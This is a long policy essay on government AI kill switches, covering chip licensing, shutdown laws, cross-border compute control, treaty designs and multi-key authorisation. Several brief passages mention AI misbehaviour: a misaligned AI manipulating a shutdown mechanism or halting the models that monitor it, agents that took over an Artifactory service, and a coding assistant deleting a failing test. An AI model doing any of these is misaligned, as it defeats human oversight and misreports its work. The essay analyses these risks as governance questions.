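These chips would also lose their authorisation whenever they lost power. If each chip had 1,000 security circuits, restarting the imagined cluster of 100,000 chips after a blackout would require 100 million new licences. The same blackout might also have cut power to the licensing office.

Anderson and Fuloria discuss protecting the meters by sharing control between organisations, keeping a backup key offline, limiting how many meters anyone can take over in a day, and letting customers override a shutdown. The first three could also protect AI clusters, though each has drawbacks. Ansari points out that nobody has settled what a shared-control system should do when one keyholder doesn't respond. Limiting shutdowns to one site an hour would give operators time to notice an attack, but it would also delay an official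 who needed to stop several companies at once.

A local override is harder to adapt to AI clusters because the owner may be the company that officials are trying to stop. Even with meters, an unrestricted override would let customers avoid paying.

NVIDIA, the leading maker of AI chips, calls built-in kill switches "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* cites the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip with built-in government access that the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. Researchers found fundamental flaws in it. NVIDIA also points out that MRI scanners and air-traffic radar systems use its chips.

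NVIDIA has a commercial interest here, because foreign customers may avoid chips that Washington can turn off. A law could also exempt the chips in scanners by covering only large clusters. But the company is right that a flaw built into a chip could be permanent, whereas a data centre can replace a faulty external switch.

This security objection is weak against the AI Kill Switch Act, because the Act gives officials no remote control over companies' machines. An attacker could forge an order, but the company's staff could call the department to check it.

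Barnett and Scher also ask how to prevent a misaligned AI, one whose goals conflict with its developers', from using an off switch to shut down other AI systems. They list this as a research question and don't answer it. A misaligned AI might benefit from stopping rival models or the models that developers use to monitor it. Sastry and colleagues warn that an autonomous AI system could manipulate a remote shutdown mechanism in the chips.

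The agents that took over OpenAI's Artifactory service in July make this worry more credible, although they didn't attack a shutdown system. A government that built one would be wise to keep it off any network that AI agents can reach.

### Losing a model that people depend on

A hospital might use a model to summarise patients' records, draft discharge letters and flag urgent scans. If the model stops at 2 a.m., the staff can do this work, but more slowly, and a patient with an urgent scan may wait longer. The harm would be greater if the hospital no longer employed enough people to do the work. A utility that uses a model to forecast demand could return to its old software for a while, but if an AI agent operates the utility's equipment, an engineer has to be ready to take over immediately.

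A sudden halt can also leave work half finished. A-Team Insight's *Why an AI ‘Kill Switch’ Is Harder Than It Sounds* warns that actions an agent has already started may continue after the model stops. Suppose an agent is paying 1,000 suppliers when officials shut the model down. It has sent 400 payments and queued another 100. If the accounts staff don't know about the queued payments, they may pay those 100 suppliers twice.

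Shutting down a whole data centre can harm customers who don't use the model. A-Team Insight gives the example of financial firms, whose trading and settlement systems may rely on the same infrastructure. To reduce this harm, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends keeping AI chips and important ordinary computing in separate data centres. Operators could also unplug only particular chips or servers.

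Small businesses may have the most trouble with a shutdown. Darren Guccione, head of the security company Keeper Security, says in ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* that they are more likely to depend on a single model. Gary Barlet of Illumio, another security company, says a shutdown could disrupt businesses' work overnight. Neither estimates the damage. The withdrawal of Anthropic's Fable model in June is little help in estimating it, because Fable had been public for only three days and few businesses could have come to depend on it.

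Halting a training run does much less harm to outsiders, because nobody is using the unfinished model. If the developer saves the weights every three hours, a halt destroys an hour and a half of work on average. On 50,000 chips, that work is worth $150,000. If each of the 3.65 false alarms in the earlier example stopped the chips for a day, the total cost over ten years would be about $9 million. A real alarm could cost more, because the latest saved copy might contain the same fault and the developer would have to go back to an older one.

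### Would companies hide incidents?

A company that reports an incident, as the AI Kill Switch Act would require, may be giving officials the evidence they need to shut it down. Suppose that if the developer with sales of $129 million a day reports an incident, it has a one-in-twenty chance of losing a fifth of those sales for 18 days. Its expected loss is $23 million. It could instead hide the incident for 100 days past the reporting deadline and risk a fine of up to $200 million, if the Act's $2 million daily limit applies. But if it sees only a one-in-ten chance of getting caught, the expected fine is $20 million, slightly less than the expected loss from reporting. The company might also fear for its reputation, or expect a harsher order if officials found out. Audits and whistleblower protection would discourage hiding incidents by raising the chance of discovery.

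A company could also avoid looking for problems. The Act's deadline runs from the day a company learns of an incident, so weak monitoring leaves it with less to report. OpenAI left its reasoning monitors off in July. Nothing suggests it did so to avoid a report, but a shutdown law could give companies a reason to leave such gaps. Legislators should require monitoring as well as reporting.

The Act's broad definition of an incident could lead companies to report too much. A cautious company might file a report every time a coding assistant deletes a failing test, and officials might miss a serious warning among hundreds of trivial ones.

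American aviation has a partial solution to the problem of unreported mistakes. Pilots can report mistakes confidentially to NASA, and the regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that they report promptly. An AI company couldn't expect confidentiality while a dangerous model was still running, because officials might need to act. But a law could promise lighter penalties to companies that report early.

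Thierer's concern that companies will treat the legal minimum as enough could also apply to their customers. A hospital might assume a government switch makes a model safe and neglect its own controls. But many organisations already lack good controls. According to ITPro, the software company Kiteworks surveyed 459 security and compliance professionals and found that 79 per cent had no tested way to shut down an active AI agent in real time. A legal minimum could improve on that, although the AI Kill Switch Act would set one only for large developers.

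### Graduated measures, backups and drills

Supporters of a switch can reply that officials don't have to begin with a full shutdown. They could first order the company to block a suspect model from using outside tools, but let it keep answering questions while engineers do the second check. That would make a six-hour delay less dangerous without cutting off the hospital. It would do little if the model's answers were themselves dangerous, for example if they helped someone make a weapon.

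Limited measures also require preparation. A-Team Insight advises firms to record which AI systems they use and what depends on them, and to plan how to isolate a system and restore it later. Customers can prepare better if they know what a halt would cover, but Frazier (2026) complains in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that this remains dangerously unclear.

Barlet advises businesses to arrange alternative models, but an alternative helps only if its provider has spare capacity. Suppose two providers can each handle 100 million requests a day and normally handle 80 million. If one stops, the other can take only 20 million of the displaced requests, and the remaining three-quarters go unanswered. Hospitals would need priority for the spare capacity. An earlier version of the halted model could run on the same chips, but it might have the same fault. If officials stopped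 every large developer at once, customers would have to rely on models they run themselves or on their own staff.

Drills would help customers find out which of their work depends on AI. ControlAI's proposed five-minute shutdown every six months would interrupt service for about ten minutes a year. A hospital might discover during a planned drill that its pharmacy can't dispense drugs without the model. A five-minute drill wouldn't show whether the pharmacy could manage for a week, but the hospital could test that by having one ward work without AI for several days.

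## What does one country's switch mean for other countries?

When a government stops an AI system, people in other countries can lose it too. The American export order of June 2026 against Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models cut off British users, and the British government had no say in it. Few countries could do the same to the United States, because most AI computing takes place there, belongs to American companies or runs on chips that American companies designed.

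### Who controls the world's AI compute?

Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu (2025), in *AI Compute Sovereignty*, ask how much AI compute a country has on its territory, which countries' companies own the data centres, and which countries' companies supply the chips. Location, ownership and chip supply each give a government a different way to interfere. The host country can close a site or cut its power. The owner's home country can order the company to shut the site down from abroad. The chip supplier's country can stop further deliveries, and if the chips contained a remote control, it could also switch off those already delivered.

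The United States leads on all three. About 72 per cent of the AI compute installed since 2022 is in the United States and 10 per cent is in China, according to estimates in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to a separate Epoch AI dataset. Most countries have very little AI compute. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that researchers found cloud data centres with AI chips in only 33 countries, 24 of which had infrastructure for training.

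American companies also run many of the data centres in other countries. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) uses public information on 775 existing and planned projects outside the United States, up to the third quarter of 2024. American companies operated 48 per cent of them by investment value, and 56 per cent of those intended for AI. The paper combines the first figure with an estimate that 54 per cent of the world's computing capacity is in the United States. If American law applies to all of that capacity and to 48 per cent of the capacity elsewhere, it covers about 76 per cent of the world's total.

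This figure is rough because it assumes that investment is a fair measure of capacity, and more than a third of the investment had no identifiable operator. Chinese projects are also underreported, which could make the American share look too large. But Epoch's newer estimate of the AI compute on American territory suggests an even higher share for AI. If American companies run 56 per cent of AI compute outside the United States and China, and none in China, American law could reach about 82 per cent of the world's AI compute.

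A legal claim doesn't guarantee control, because the host country may have a claim of its own. But stopping a data centre is much easier than guaranteeing that it keeps running. If an American company owns a data centre in Britain, the British government could close it, and the American government could order the company to close it. Neither government could be sure of keeping it open if the other wanted it shut.

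### Britain's lost access

Britain hosts about 4 per cent of the world's AI compute but has sovereign control of only about 0.1 per cent, according to Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (2026). Foreign cloud companies run most of the rest through a control plane, the software that manages their machines. Amro Awad, one of the researchers, warned MPs that if those companies or their governments restricted access, servers in Britain "could become unusable".

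The June order took away two finished models but left British data centres running. The data centres didn't help, because Britain had no right to run the models in them. According to a legal analysis on Mondaq, even a model hosted in Britain would be vulnerable, because its developer could shut it down remotely. Customers would have little claim to compensation, since Anthropic's standard terms let it suspend a service that the law prohibits, and they exclude liability for the losses.

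The British government lobbied the White House for an exemption, according to *Cut off from the world's most powerful AI, Britain leans on Trump* (Ingham, 2026). Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records that the minister, Liz Lloyd, opened in the House of Lords on 16 June by saying that the government was investing £1.6 billion in British AI. Beeban Kidron then asked whether dependence on American companies in health, education and security was creating a "critical vulnerability". Lloyd cited the work of Britain's AI Security Institute and a £1.1 billion plan for AI hardware, and later added that the government was in touch with Washington. Another peer defended the order, saying that it was an urgent response to a security flaw and had cut off American companies too.

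He was right that the order didn't single out Britain. But when the US government first relaxed it on 26 June, only American organisations regained access to Mythos, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The European Union, which had waited weeks for an offer of access, lost it within days.

Key (2026) called the disruption minimal in *What Trump's Anthropic AI ban means for Britain*, but the damage to trust lasted longer. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September without first letting the AI Security Institute test it, although American organisations had access. Some British officials suspected that Washington had asked for this, but nobody has confirmed it (Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе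 к новой ИИ-модели*, relaying the Financial Times). OpenAI had let the institute test GPT-6 Astra before release, so American companies had not shut it out altogether.

### Kill switches in exported chips

Once a chip has been exported, its maker's government normally has no way to switch it off. American lawmakers have mostly proposed checking where exported chips are, which is a weaker power than switching them off. In May 2025, Republican Senator Tom Cotton of Arkansas introduced the Chip Security Act. As introduced, it would require export-controlled AI chips to have a way to verify their location, and sellers would have to tell the Commerce Department if a chip turned up somewhere it shouldn't be. The department would also study whether to require further controls.

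The reason was smuggling, and the evidence for it has grown. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought computing power equal to 660,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total. The true number could be from 290,000 to 1.6 million. China also recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

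On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market to comply with American export rules. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for chip tracking and American experts' claims that remote shutdown technology was mature. It published no evidence that the H20 contained tracking or remote shutdown technology. Nvidia denied the allegation, and within a week published its statement rejecting backdoors and kill switches in all its chips.

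China's concern went beyond what the bill required, but it was reasonable. A Chinese company that buys a chip with a secure processor can't easily confirm that the processor only reports location, or that a later update won't let it accept a shutdown command.

The two sides have not settled the dispute. The Financial Times reported that in September 2025 the Chinese regulator told the country's largest technology companies to stop buying another Nvidia chip made for them. In December Nvidia announced optional software that would let data-centre owners monitor their chips, including their location, and said it could not disable them. The same month, President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the more powerful H200 in return for a quarter of the revenue.

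China would have much less computing power if it avoided American chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading AI chip maker, to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1 per cent by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7 per cent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Fear of a shutdown is only one of China's reasons for making its own chips, since American export controls had already made deliveries unreliable.

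An American kill switch in exported chips would probably work best on friendly countries, which would keep buying the chips. A rival that took the threat seriously would use its own chips for anything important, even if they were worse. The United States could then lose both the sale and the influence it hoped to gain from the switch.

### Why countries want their own compute

Countries that are friendly to the United States also want to depend on it less. Two days after the June order, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said countries would be making a mistake if they didn't "build out and diversify", according to Bloomberg's *Carney Says Anthropic Ban Shows Risk of Relying on Big AI Models* (2026). In July a House of Commons committee warned that British scientists could lose access to key technologies "at a whim" (Times Higher Education's *UK scientists at risk of losing AI access ‘at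 a whim’* (2026)). The EU's Cloud and AI Development Act has four levels of sovereignty, with different requirements for European ownership and location. It aims to keep foreign providers from running cloud services for sensitive work, according to Tech Policy Press' *Which AI Sovereignty Are You Buying?*

Digital sovereignty, a country's control over the technology it relies on, is expensive. An H100 cost about $30,000 in 2025, so the chips alone for a cluster of 100,000 would cost $3 billion. Britain's whole programme is £1.6 billion, or about $2.1 billion at $1.30 to the pound. The government doesn't claim the programme will make the country self-sufficient. Lloyd told the Lords that sovereignty was about having technologies other countries can't do without, which would give Britain something to bargain with. The Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* also argues that full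 self-sufficiency is too expensive and slow, and impossible for most countries.

Buying "sovereign" services from American companies may not help much either. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* found that products from Nvidia, Microsoft and others give governments more control over infrastructure and data, but often leave them dependent in a different way.

The Oxford researchers propose that Britain develop advanced AI with Canada, France, Japan and South Korea, in a consortium like CERN, the European physics laboratory. The consortium would protect its members from an American shutdown, but any worldwide halt would then need the agreement of one more frontier developer. If each government with a frontier cluster has a 90 per cent chance of joining a halt and decides independently, the chance that all of them join is about 73 per cent with three governments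 and about 35 per cent with ten. Governments influence one another, so the real odds would differ, but the others could still decide to carry on because one refused.

*What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, on the website for MIRI's book, likewise warns that a halt gets harder as chips spread. It recommends that governments start tracking AI chips internally now, even if they aren't yet convinced of the danger. A country could track its chips and still build its own data centres, so sovereignty doesn't have to make a later halt impossible. But a government that fears a foreign kill switch may not want to tell other countries where its chips are.

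### A shared off switch

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside proposed a "symmetric international off-switch" in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), so that rival countries would stop together. If only the United States halted its clusters, China could catch up, so American officials would hesitate to halt them even when they thought the danger was real. A shared switch would remove that reason to hesitate, provided each side could check that the other had stopped.

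MIRI has worked out in more detail how a treaty might do this. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) outlines a draft treaty that would create a new international agency, modelled on the one that inspects nuclear sites. Countries would have to move their AI chips into facilities that the agency monitored. The limit would be very low, about eight H100s, which cost $200,000 to $300,000. The treaty would ban AI research and the largest training runs, and monitor medium-sized runs. Inference could continue as long as nobody had already trained a dangerous model.

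Inspectors could probably find a big cluster even if a country hid it, since MIRI calculates on its website that 10,000 chips running on diesel would use about one tanker of fuel a day. Scher thinks that roughly three factories make the main processors for nearly all AI chips, so inspectors could count new processors as they left the factories. If a country suspected another of hiding a data centre, it could ask for a special inspection. Scher is much less sure that anyone could find small clusters or confirm that researchers had stopped work.

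Under this treaty, nobody would need to trigger a halt, because the ban on large training runs would apply from the start. The harder decisions would be when to lift the ban and what to do if a model already in use turned out to be dangerous, and Scher doesn't settle who would make them.

A country that broke the rules or refused to join would first face closer inspection, export controls, sanctions, visa bans and frozen assets. If those failed, Scher would consider destroying its AI infrastructure. He cites Stuxnet (the computer attack that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges) and the 2025 American and Israeli air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites as evidence that countries sometimes use force to stop a dangerous technology. He admits he doesn't know how well the strikes worked.

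No such treaty is close. Chatham House thinks AI needs at least some global governance, possibly including kill switches for models, but calls this a "non-starter" without the United States. The Trump administration prefers deals with individual countries. Its June order cut off foreign safety institutes, which weakened the shared evidence that governments would need before agreeing to stop.

### Would sharing take power away from the strongest?

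How one country's switch affects other countries depends partly on the treaty's voting rule. Suppose the treaty lets members vote on an emergency halt, and the United States has 72 per cent of the members' AI compute.

| Rule for ordering a halt | Who could halt everyone | Who could block a halt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any member may order one | Every member | Nobody |
| Majority, with votes in proportion to compute | The United States alone | The United States alone |
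| Majority, with one vote per country | Any majority, even of countries with no large clusters | Half the members |
| The United States and China must both agree | Only the two together | Either of them |

The United States would probably not accept a rule that let countries with no clusters shut down American ones. The last rule seems the most realistic, since it would prevent either power from shutting down clusters worldwide on its own, but it would also leave smaller countries dependent on both.

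Enforcement favours the strongest countries even more. The sanctions on North Korea that Scher cites came from the UN Security Council, where the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto a resolution. The United States and China, which have the most AI compute, could therefore block sanctions against themselves. Bombing a small country's data centre would be dangerous, but bombing one in China or the United States could start a nuclear war. Scher compares part of his plan to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which let five countries keep their nuclear weapons while the others promised not to build any. An AI treaty that stopped new developers but let existing ones keep running their models could create a similar divide.

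A treaty would also leave the switch with national leaders. Each government would need the power to stop clusters at home to comply, so joining could give an authoritarian executive the power it wanted. The executive might accuse a critic's company of breaking the treaty and leave a loyal company alone. Scher also worries that the United States and China might both divert chips and scientists to secret government projects. Such a project could leave the executive with the only advanced AI in the country.

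Foreign inspectors could make both abuses harder, because the president couldn't dismiss them. They could report that the critic's cluster had followed the rules, or that the government was hiding a cluster of its own. To do that, they would need access to government and military sites as well as private ones, and the right to publish what they found. The most powerful countries would probably resist granting either.

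## Can the power be divided so that no one person controls it?

A president can't dismiss foreign inspectors but can more easily replace most of the domestic officials who might restrain the use of a kill switch. A legislature can write limits into the law, and engineers can design chips that ignore a command unless several people have signed it. Each safeguard prevents some abuses, but nearly all of them make the switch slower or less reliable in a real emergency.

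### Legal limits on a shutdown order

Narrow triggers make it harder to pass off a trivial fault as an emergency. A law could require evidence of a specific event, such as a model copying its weights to an outside machine or continuing to run after its operator told it to stop. A coding assistant deleting a failing test would no longer justify a shutdown. But a list of known dangers leaves out new ones. For this reason, Sastry and colleagues want regulators to review their thresholds at least once a year, but a review also gives officials a chance to redefine whom the law covers. Congress could set outer limits that no review can cross, for example by permanently excluding personal computers and small clusters.

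A judge could approve an order before it takes effect, as judges do with search warrants. Federal judges keep their posts for life, so a president can't easily intimidate them. But explaining the evidence to a judge might take several hours, and the company may not be there to dispute it. The law could instead let an official order an immediate halt that expires unless a judge confirms it within 48 hours.

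Whether a halt needs prior approval could depend on what it would stop. In the imagined cluster, wrongly halting the 50,000 training chips for two days would cost the developer $4.8 million at $2 per chip-hour, while wrongly halting the model that hospitals use could injure patients. It therefore makes sense to allow immediate halts to training and require prior approval for most halts to inference. In either case, the judge would need an independent technical adviser, since otherwise only the government's engineers might understand the logs.

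An expiry date stops an official from prolonging a shutdown by doing nothing. The Securities and Exchange Commission got around its ten-day limit by issuing new orders on the same facts. A kill switch law should therefore require new evidence for an extension and give the decision to someone other than the official who issued the order. But a dangerous model could return to service if the order expires because a hearing ran late or the company withheld its logs until the deadline. The law could let a judge add a few days in those cases.

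If officials publish their reasons for each shutdown order, outsiders can check whether they treat similar companies alike. This works only if officials also explain why they did not act on other serious incidents, because they can favour a company by leaving it alone. If the reasons would reveal a flaw that attackers could exploit, the government could publish the order, its legal basis and its expiry date immediately, and hold back the technical details until the company has fixed the flaw.

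Compensation for wrongful orders would help a company survive until it wins in court, and would give the government a reason to check its evidence. The developer of the imagined cluster could claim $2.4 million a day for its idle training chips alone. Compensation would deter careless orders better than malicious ones, because a president who wants to hurt a critic can do it with taxpayers' money. Fear of a large bill might also make an official hesitate in a real emergency.

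Whoever decides when a company may restart can bargain over the terms, as officials did with Anthropic in June. Giving that decision to a court or a second agency, instead of the official who ordered the halt, would make such bargaining harder. But that body might know less about the danger, and might refuse every restart because nobody would blame it for being cautious. It would be safer to let a halt lapse unless the second body votes to extend it, so that a company never needs permission to resume.

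None of these limits applies when an official threatens a shutdown by telephone, because there is no order to review. Sastry and colleagues recommend whistleblower protections, inspectors general and public reports on a regulator's activities. A legislature could also require officials to record every conversation in which they mention a possible shutdown. Some officials would ignore the requirement, but the company could then show a court that those officials had broken the law.

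### How many people should have to agree?

Cryptography can enforce a rule that several people must agree before a cluster is shut down. Suppose five people each hold a secret key, and the chips in the cluster stop only if a command carries signatures from at least three of them. An official sends the proposed command and the evidence to all five, and each examines the evidence and signs or refuses. Once three have signed, the official sends the command to the chips, which check the signatures against a list stored in the hardware.

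The number of keys required determines whether a wrongful shutdown or a failure to shut down is more likely. Suppose each keyholder independently has a 10 per cent chance of agreeing to a wrongful shutdown, and a 10 per cent chance of failing to act when a shutdown is needed, perhaps because they are asleep or unconvinced.

| Keys required, out of five | Chance that a wrongful shutdown goes ahead | Chance that a needed shutdown fails |
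| --- | --- | --- |
| One | 41% | 0.001% |
| Two | 8.1% | 0.046% |
| Three | 0.86% | 0.86% |
| Four | 0.046% | 8.1% |
| Five | 0.001% | 41% |

Suppose five people each hold a key, and each independently has a 10 per cent chance of agreeing to a wrongful shutdown and a 10 per cent chance of refusing a justified one. If one key is enough, all five have to refuse to prevent a wrongful shutdown. The chance of that is 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent, which leaves a 41 per cent chance that somebody agrees. If three keys are needed, at least three people have to make the same mistake. There are ten ways to choose three people out of five, each with a probability of 0.1³ × 0.9², for a total of 0.81 per cent. Adding the chance that four or five people agree brings the figure to 0.86 per cent. The three-key rule therefore cuts both risks to about a twelfth of what they would be with one official acting alone.

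These figures are for a single attempt. If an official could make the same wrongful request 20 times, and the keyholders decided afresh each time, the chance of at least one success under the three-key rule would be about 16 per cent. A rule against repeating a rejected request without new evidence would prevent most of this added risk.

The number of keys required could also depend on how long the halt lasts. Suppose any two keyholders can stop a cluster for three days, but extending the halt takes three. A needed shutdown would then fail to start only 0.046 per cent of the time. A wrongful one would start 8.1 per cent of the time but, if the vote to extend were independent of the first vote, would last beyond three days only 0.07 per cent of the time. Short, mistaken halts would be more common under this arrangement, which is tolerable for training but much less so for a hospital that relies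 on the cluster.

### What if the keyholders aren't independent?

The calculation holds only if the keyholders decide independently. If a president controls one of the five, the chance of a wrongful shutdown under the three-key rule rises from 0.86 to 5.2 per cent. Control of two raises it to 27 per cent, and control of three makes it certain. Those three could also block a shutdown of the president's own clusters, because the other two wouldn't have enough keys.

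Requiring more keys does little to protect against a president who controls the keyholders. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that the president controls all five. Under the three-key rule, the overall chance of a wrongful shutdown is 5.8 per cent. Requiring all five keys lowers it only to 5.0 per cent, while the chance that a needed shutdown fails jumps to 41 per cent.

A president could get this control without bribery by choosing five people who already agree with the president. Dismissing the first one who refuses would also be enough, because the other four would see that they could be dismissed for refusing too.

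Keyholders could also all make the same mistake without being pressured, for example if all five relied on one intelligence summary that contained an error. To check the summary, they would need their own engineers and direct access to the company's logs. Sastry and colleagues, who discuss a similar arrangement for approving training runs, warn that some of this information would be commercially sensitive. They suggest that cryptographic proofs might confirm particular facts about a run without revealing the rest.

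### Can a president dismiss the keyholders?

In the United States, a president can now dismiss most of the officials who might hold a key. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), six of the nine Supreme Court justices ruled that Congress could not protect members of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law, from dismissal. The statute had let a president remove the five commissioners during their seven-year terms only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, because their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities.

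The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, so the president must be able to dismiss anyone who uses it. The ruling, on 29 June 2026, overturned *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision that had allowed Congress to protect the commissioners from dismissal at will. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the president can probably now dismiss members of dozens of similar commissions at will. The court counts enforcing a law against private parties as executive power, so a commission that ordered companies to shut down their clusters would be using that power.

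The main exception is the Federal Reserve, the central bank. On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the court upheld, by five votes to four, the Federal Reserve governors' protection from dismissal without cause. The president must give a governor notice and a hearing before a dismissal takes effect, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026). Courts can also keep the governor in office while they review the case. An AI commission would struggle to claim the same exception, because the exception rests on a tradition that goes back to the country's first national banks.

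Even before the ruling, legal protection did little for officials in practice. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the Supreme Court had used emergency orders to let Trump dismiss members of three other agencies. A lower court ordered Slaughter's reinstatement, but the justices suspended that order while they considered her case. The final ruling came 15 months after her dismissal, a delay that would be far too long to help a keyholder fired for refusing to sign a wrongful order.

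James Burnham, a lawyer who served in both Trump administrations, told NPR that agencies cannot be independent because everything in government has to belong to one of the three branches. Slaughter answered that independence lets commissioners decide "on the merits, about the facts", according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). The majority opinion adds a serious argument about responsibility, which is that voters know whom to blame when one president is in charge. This applies to a kill switch, since five people who sign a disastrous order can each blame the other four. But voters have to wait for the next election to punish a president, and a president could use a shutdown to influence that election.

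Congress still has some ways to stop a president from controlling a commission. The Congressional Research Service lists Senate confirmation, a minimum number of members present and a requirement for more than a simple majority. Suppose a commission has five seats, with at most three held by one party, and needs four votes to order a halt. If the president dismisses the two opposition members, the remaining three can't order a halt until the Senate confirms a replacement. The law would have to require four votes rather than four-fifths of the members in office, because the remaining three could meet a four-fifths requirement by themselves.

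This would protect a critic's company from a wrongful order, but it would also let the president disable the switch by dismissing two people. A president might do that to protect a favoured developer whose model was dangerous. The Congressional Research Service warns that such voting rules could also make an agency slow or unable to act.

Judges are probably the best source of independence. Requiring court approval in effect gives a judge one of the keys, and the president can't take it back. Career civil servants would be a less certain choice, because the ruling left open how far Congress can still protect them. A cloud company could hold a key too, though it would have a commercial reason to refuse. The government might object to giving any outsider a veto over executive decisions, since the majority opinion puts so much weight on having one person in charge. That objection would be weaker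 against a judge, because American courts have long approved warrants.

### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

Some engineers want to build limits on the government's power into the chips themselves. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a smaller "guarantee processor" that handles all the data entering and leaving the chip. This processor can produce a signed statement about the chip's work, for example that a training run used less than a certain amount of compute, without revealing the model. If somebody opens the case, the system erases its secret keys and can burn out tiny fuses to disable the chip permanently. The designers would publish the whole design so that rival governments could inspect it.

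The power a government gains depends on how it uses the processor. If the processor only verifies claims, the government gains no new way to stop anyone. A government could also load the same rules onto every chip, such as a ban on training runs above a certain size. Petrie and colleagues point out that common rules make it hard to target one company. Operating licences allow targeting, because an authority can refuse to renew one company's licence. Petrie and colleagues consider an expiring licence the only reliable remote off switch, since a chip's owner could block a shutdown command.

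Rules that apply to everyone can still be unfair. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) warns that a group of countries could write a rule to slow a type of chip or model that mainly one rival uses. A domestic government could do the same to a company with an unusual design. The paper's main protection is to require all members of a small group of major states to sign any new rule.

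That protection creates a problem when the rules expire. Each set of rules would last perhaps three months, so that nobody could keep using an outdated version, and chips without current rules would lock. One state could then make demands of the others by threatening to sign nothing and let everyone's chips lock. The paper's solution is to require unanimity for new rules but let a majority extend the existing ones. With only three signers, however, any two could still threaten to let the chips lock unless the third gives in.

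Licences could work the opposite way. If a signature from any one of five governments keeps a chip running, it stops only if all five refuse. This is the five-key rule from the table, which has almost no wrongful shutdowns but a 41 per cent chance of failing in an emergency.

The designers could also limit what a shutdown can stop. Petrie and colleagues describe a "baseline ruleset" that would always permit small clusters and specific models that an authority had approved as safe. They compare it to a bill of rights. In the imagined cluster, the older model could keep serving hospitals even if the authority withheld every licence. But nobody could withdraw the approval if that model later proved dangerous, and engineers couldn't reliably fix a loophole in the baseline rules.

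Public logs would make it harder to grant secret favours. A licence proves that an authority issued it, but proving that no secret licence exists is more difficult. The governance paper suggests keeping each signer's key in a device that numbers its signatures in sequence. If the signers had to publish every signature, a missing number would reveal a hidden signature. The log would still not record private threats, and an attacker might learn from it which clusters had just lost their licences.

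None of this is ready to use. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible but expect strong physical security and good verification methods to take several years. They also accept that a chip can't detect whether someone searching for a software flaw intends to repair it or exploit it.

### Buterin's all-or-nothing pause

A chip could also be designed so that officials can't stop one company without stopping all the others. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposes this for industrial AI chips in *d/acc* (2025). He prefers to start by making people legally liable for the harm their AI causes, and would turn to a hardware pause only if convinced that liability wasn't enough.

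Under Buterin's proposal, each new industrial chip would contain a trusted component that lets it run only if it receives three signatures every week, one from each of three major international bodies. Consumer hardware would be exempt. At least one of the bodies would have no military ties. The signatures wouldn't be specific to a chip, so a set that authorised one chip would authorise them all. If any body withheld its signature, every chip covered by the scheme would stop at the end of the week. The aim is to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for one or two years, to give people time to prepare for dangerous AI.

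The chips need signatures from all three bodies to keep running, so any one body can halt them by refusing to sign. Suppose each body has an independent 10 per cent chance of giving in to pressure for an unjustified halt. The chance of a wrongful halt is then 27 per cent. If a halt is needed and each body has an independent 10 per cent chance of failing to act, the chance that all three keep signing is only 0.1 per cent. The proposal's protection against abuse comes from the halt affecting everyone, not from the number of signatures.

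The weekly signature also makes the switch slow, because the chips keep running for three and a half days on average after a body decides to stop signing. That is longer than the attack on Hugging Face lasted. The delay hardly matters for a pause of a year or two. Buterin calls the scheme a temporary stopgap, because he expects that in about five years a laptop will be able to do a computation that needs a supercomputer today.

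### Does stopping everyone prevent favouritism?

Buterin argues that governments would exempt their armed forces from a legal shutdown order, and that exemptions are difficult when the hardware treats all chips alike. The same feature would protect a president's critics, because an official couldn't shut down a critic's company without also shutting down a donor's. That would also make a private threat to one company much less believable.

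This protection lasts only while everybody depends on the same chips. A company with 30,000 older chips that lack the component could keep running while its rivals stopped. A government could order unrestricted chips for its own use, and Buterin relies on random inspections to catch this. The governance paper on hardware guarantees describes a worse case, in which a state secretly finds a way around the controls on its own chips and then refuses to sign for anyone else's. That state could then choose winners, which the design was supposed to prevent.

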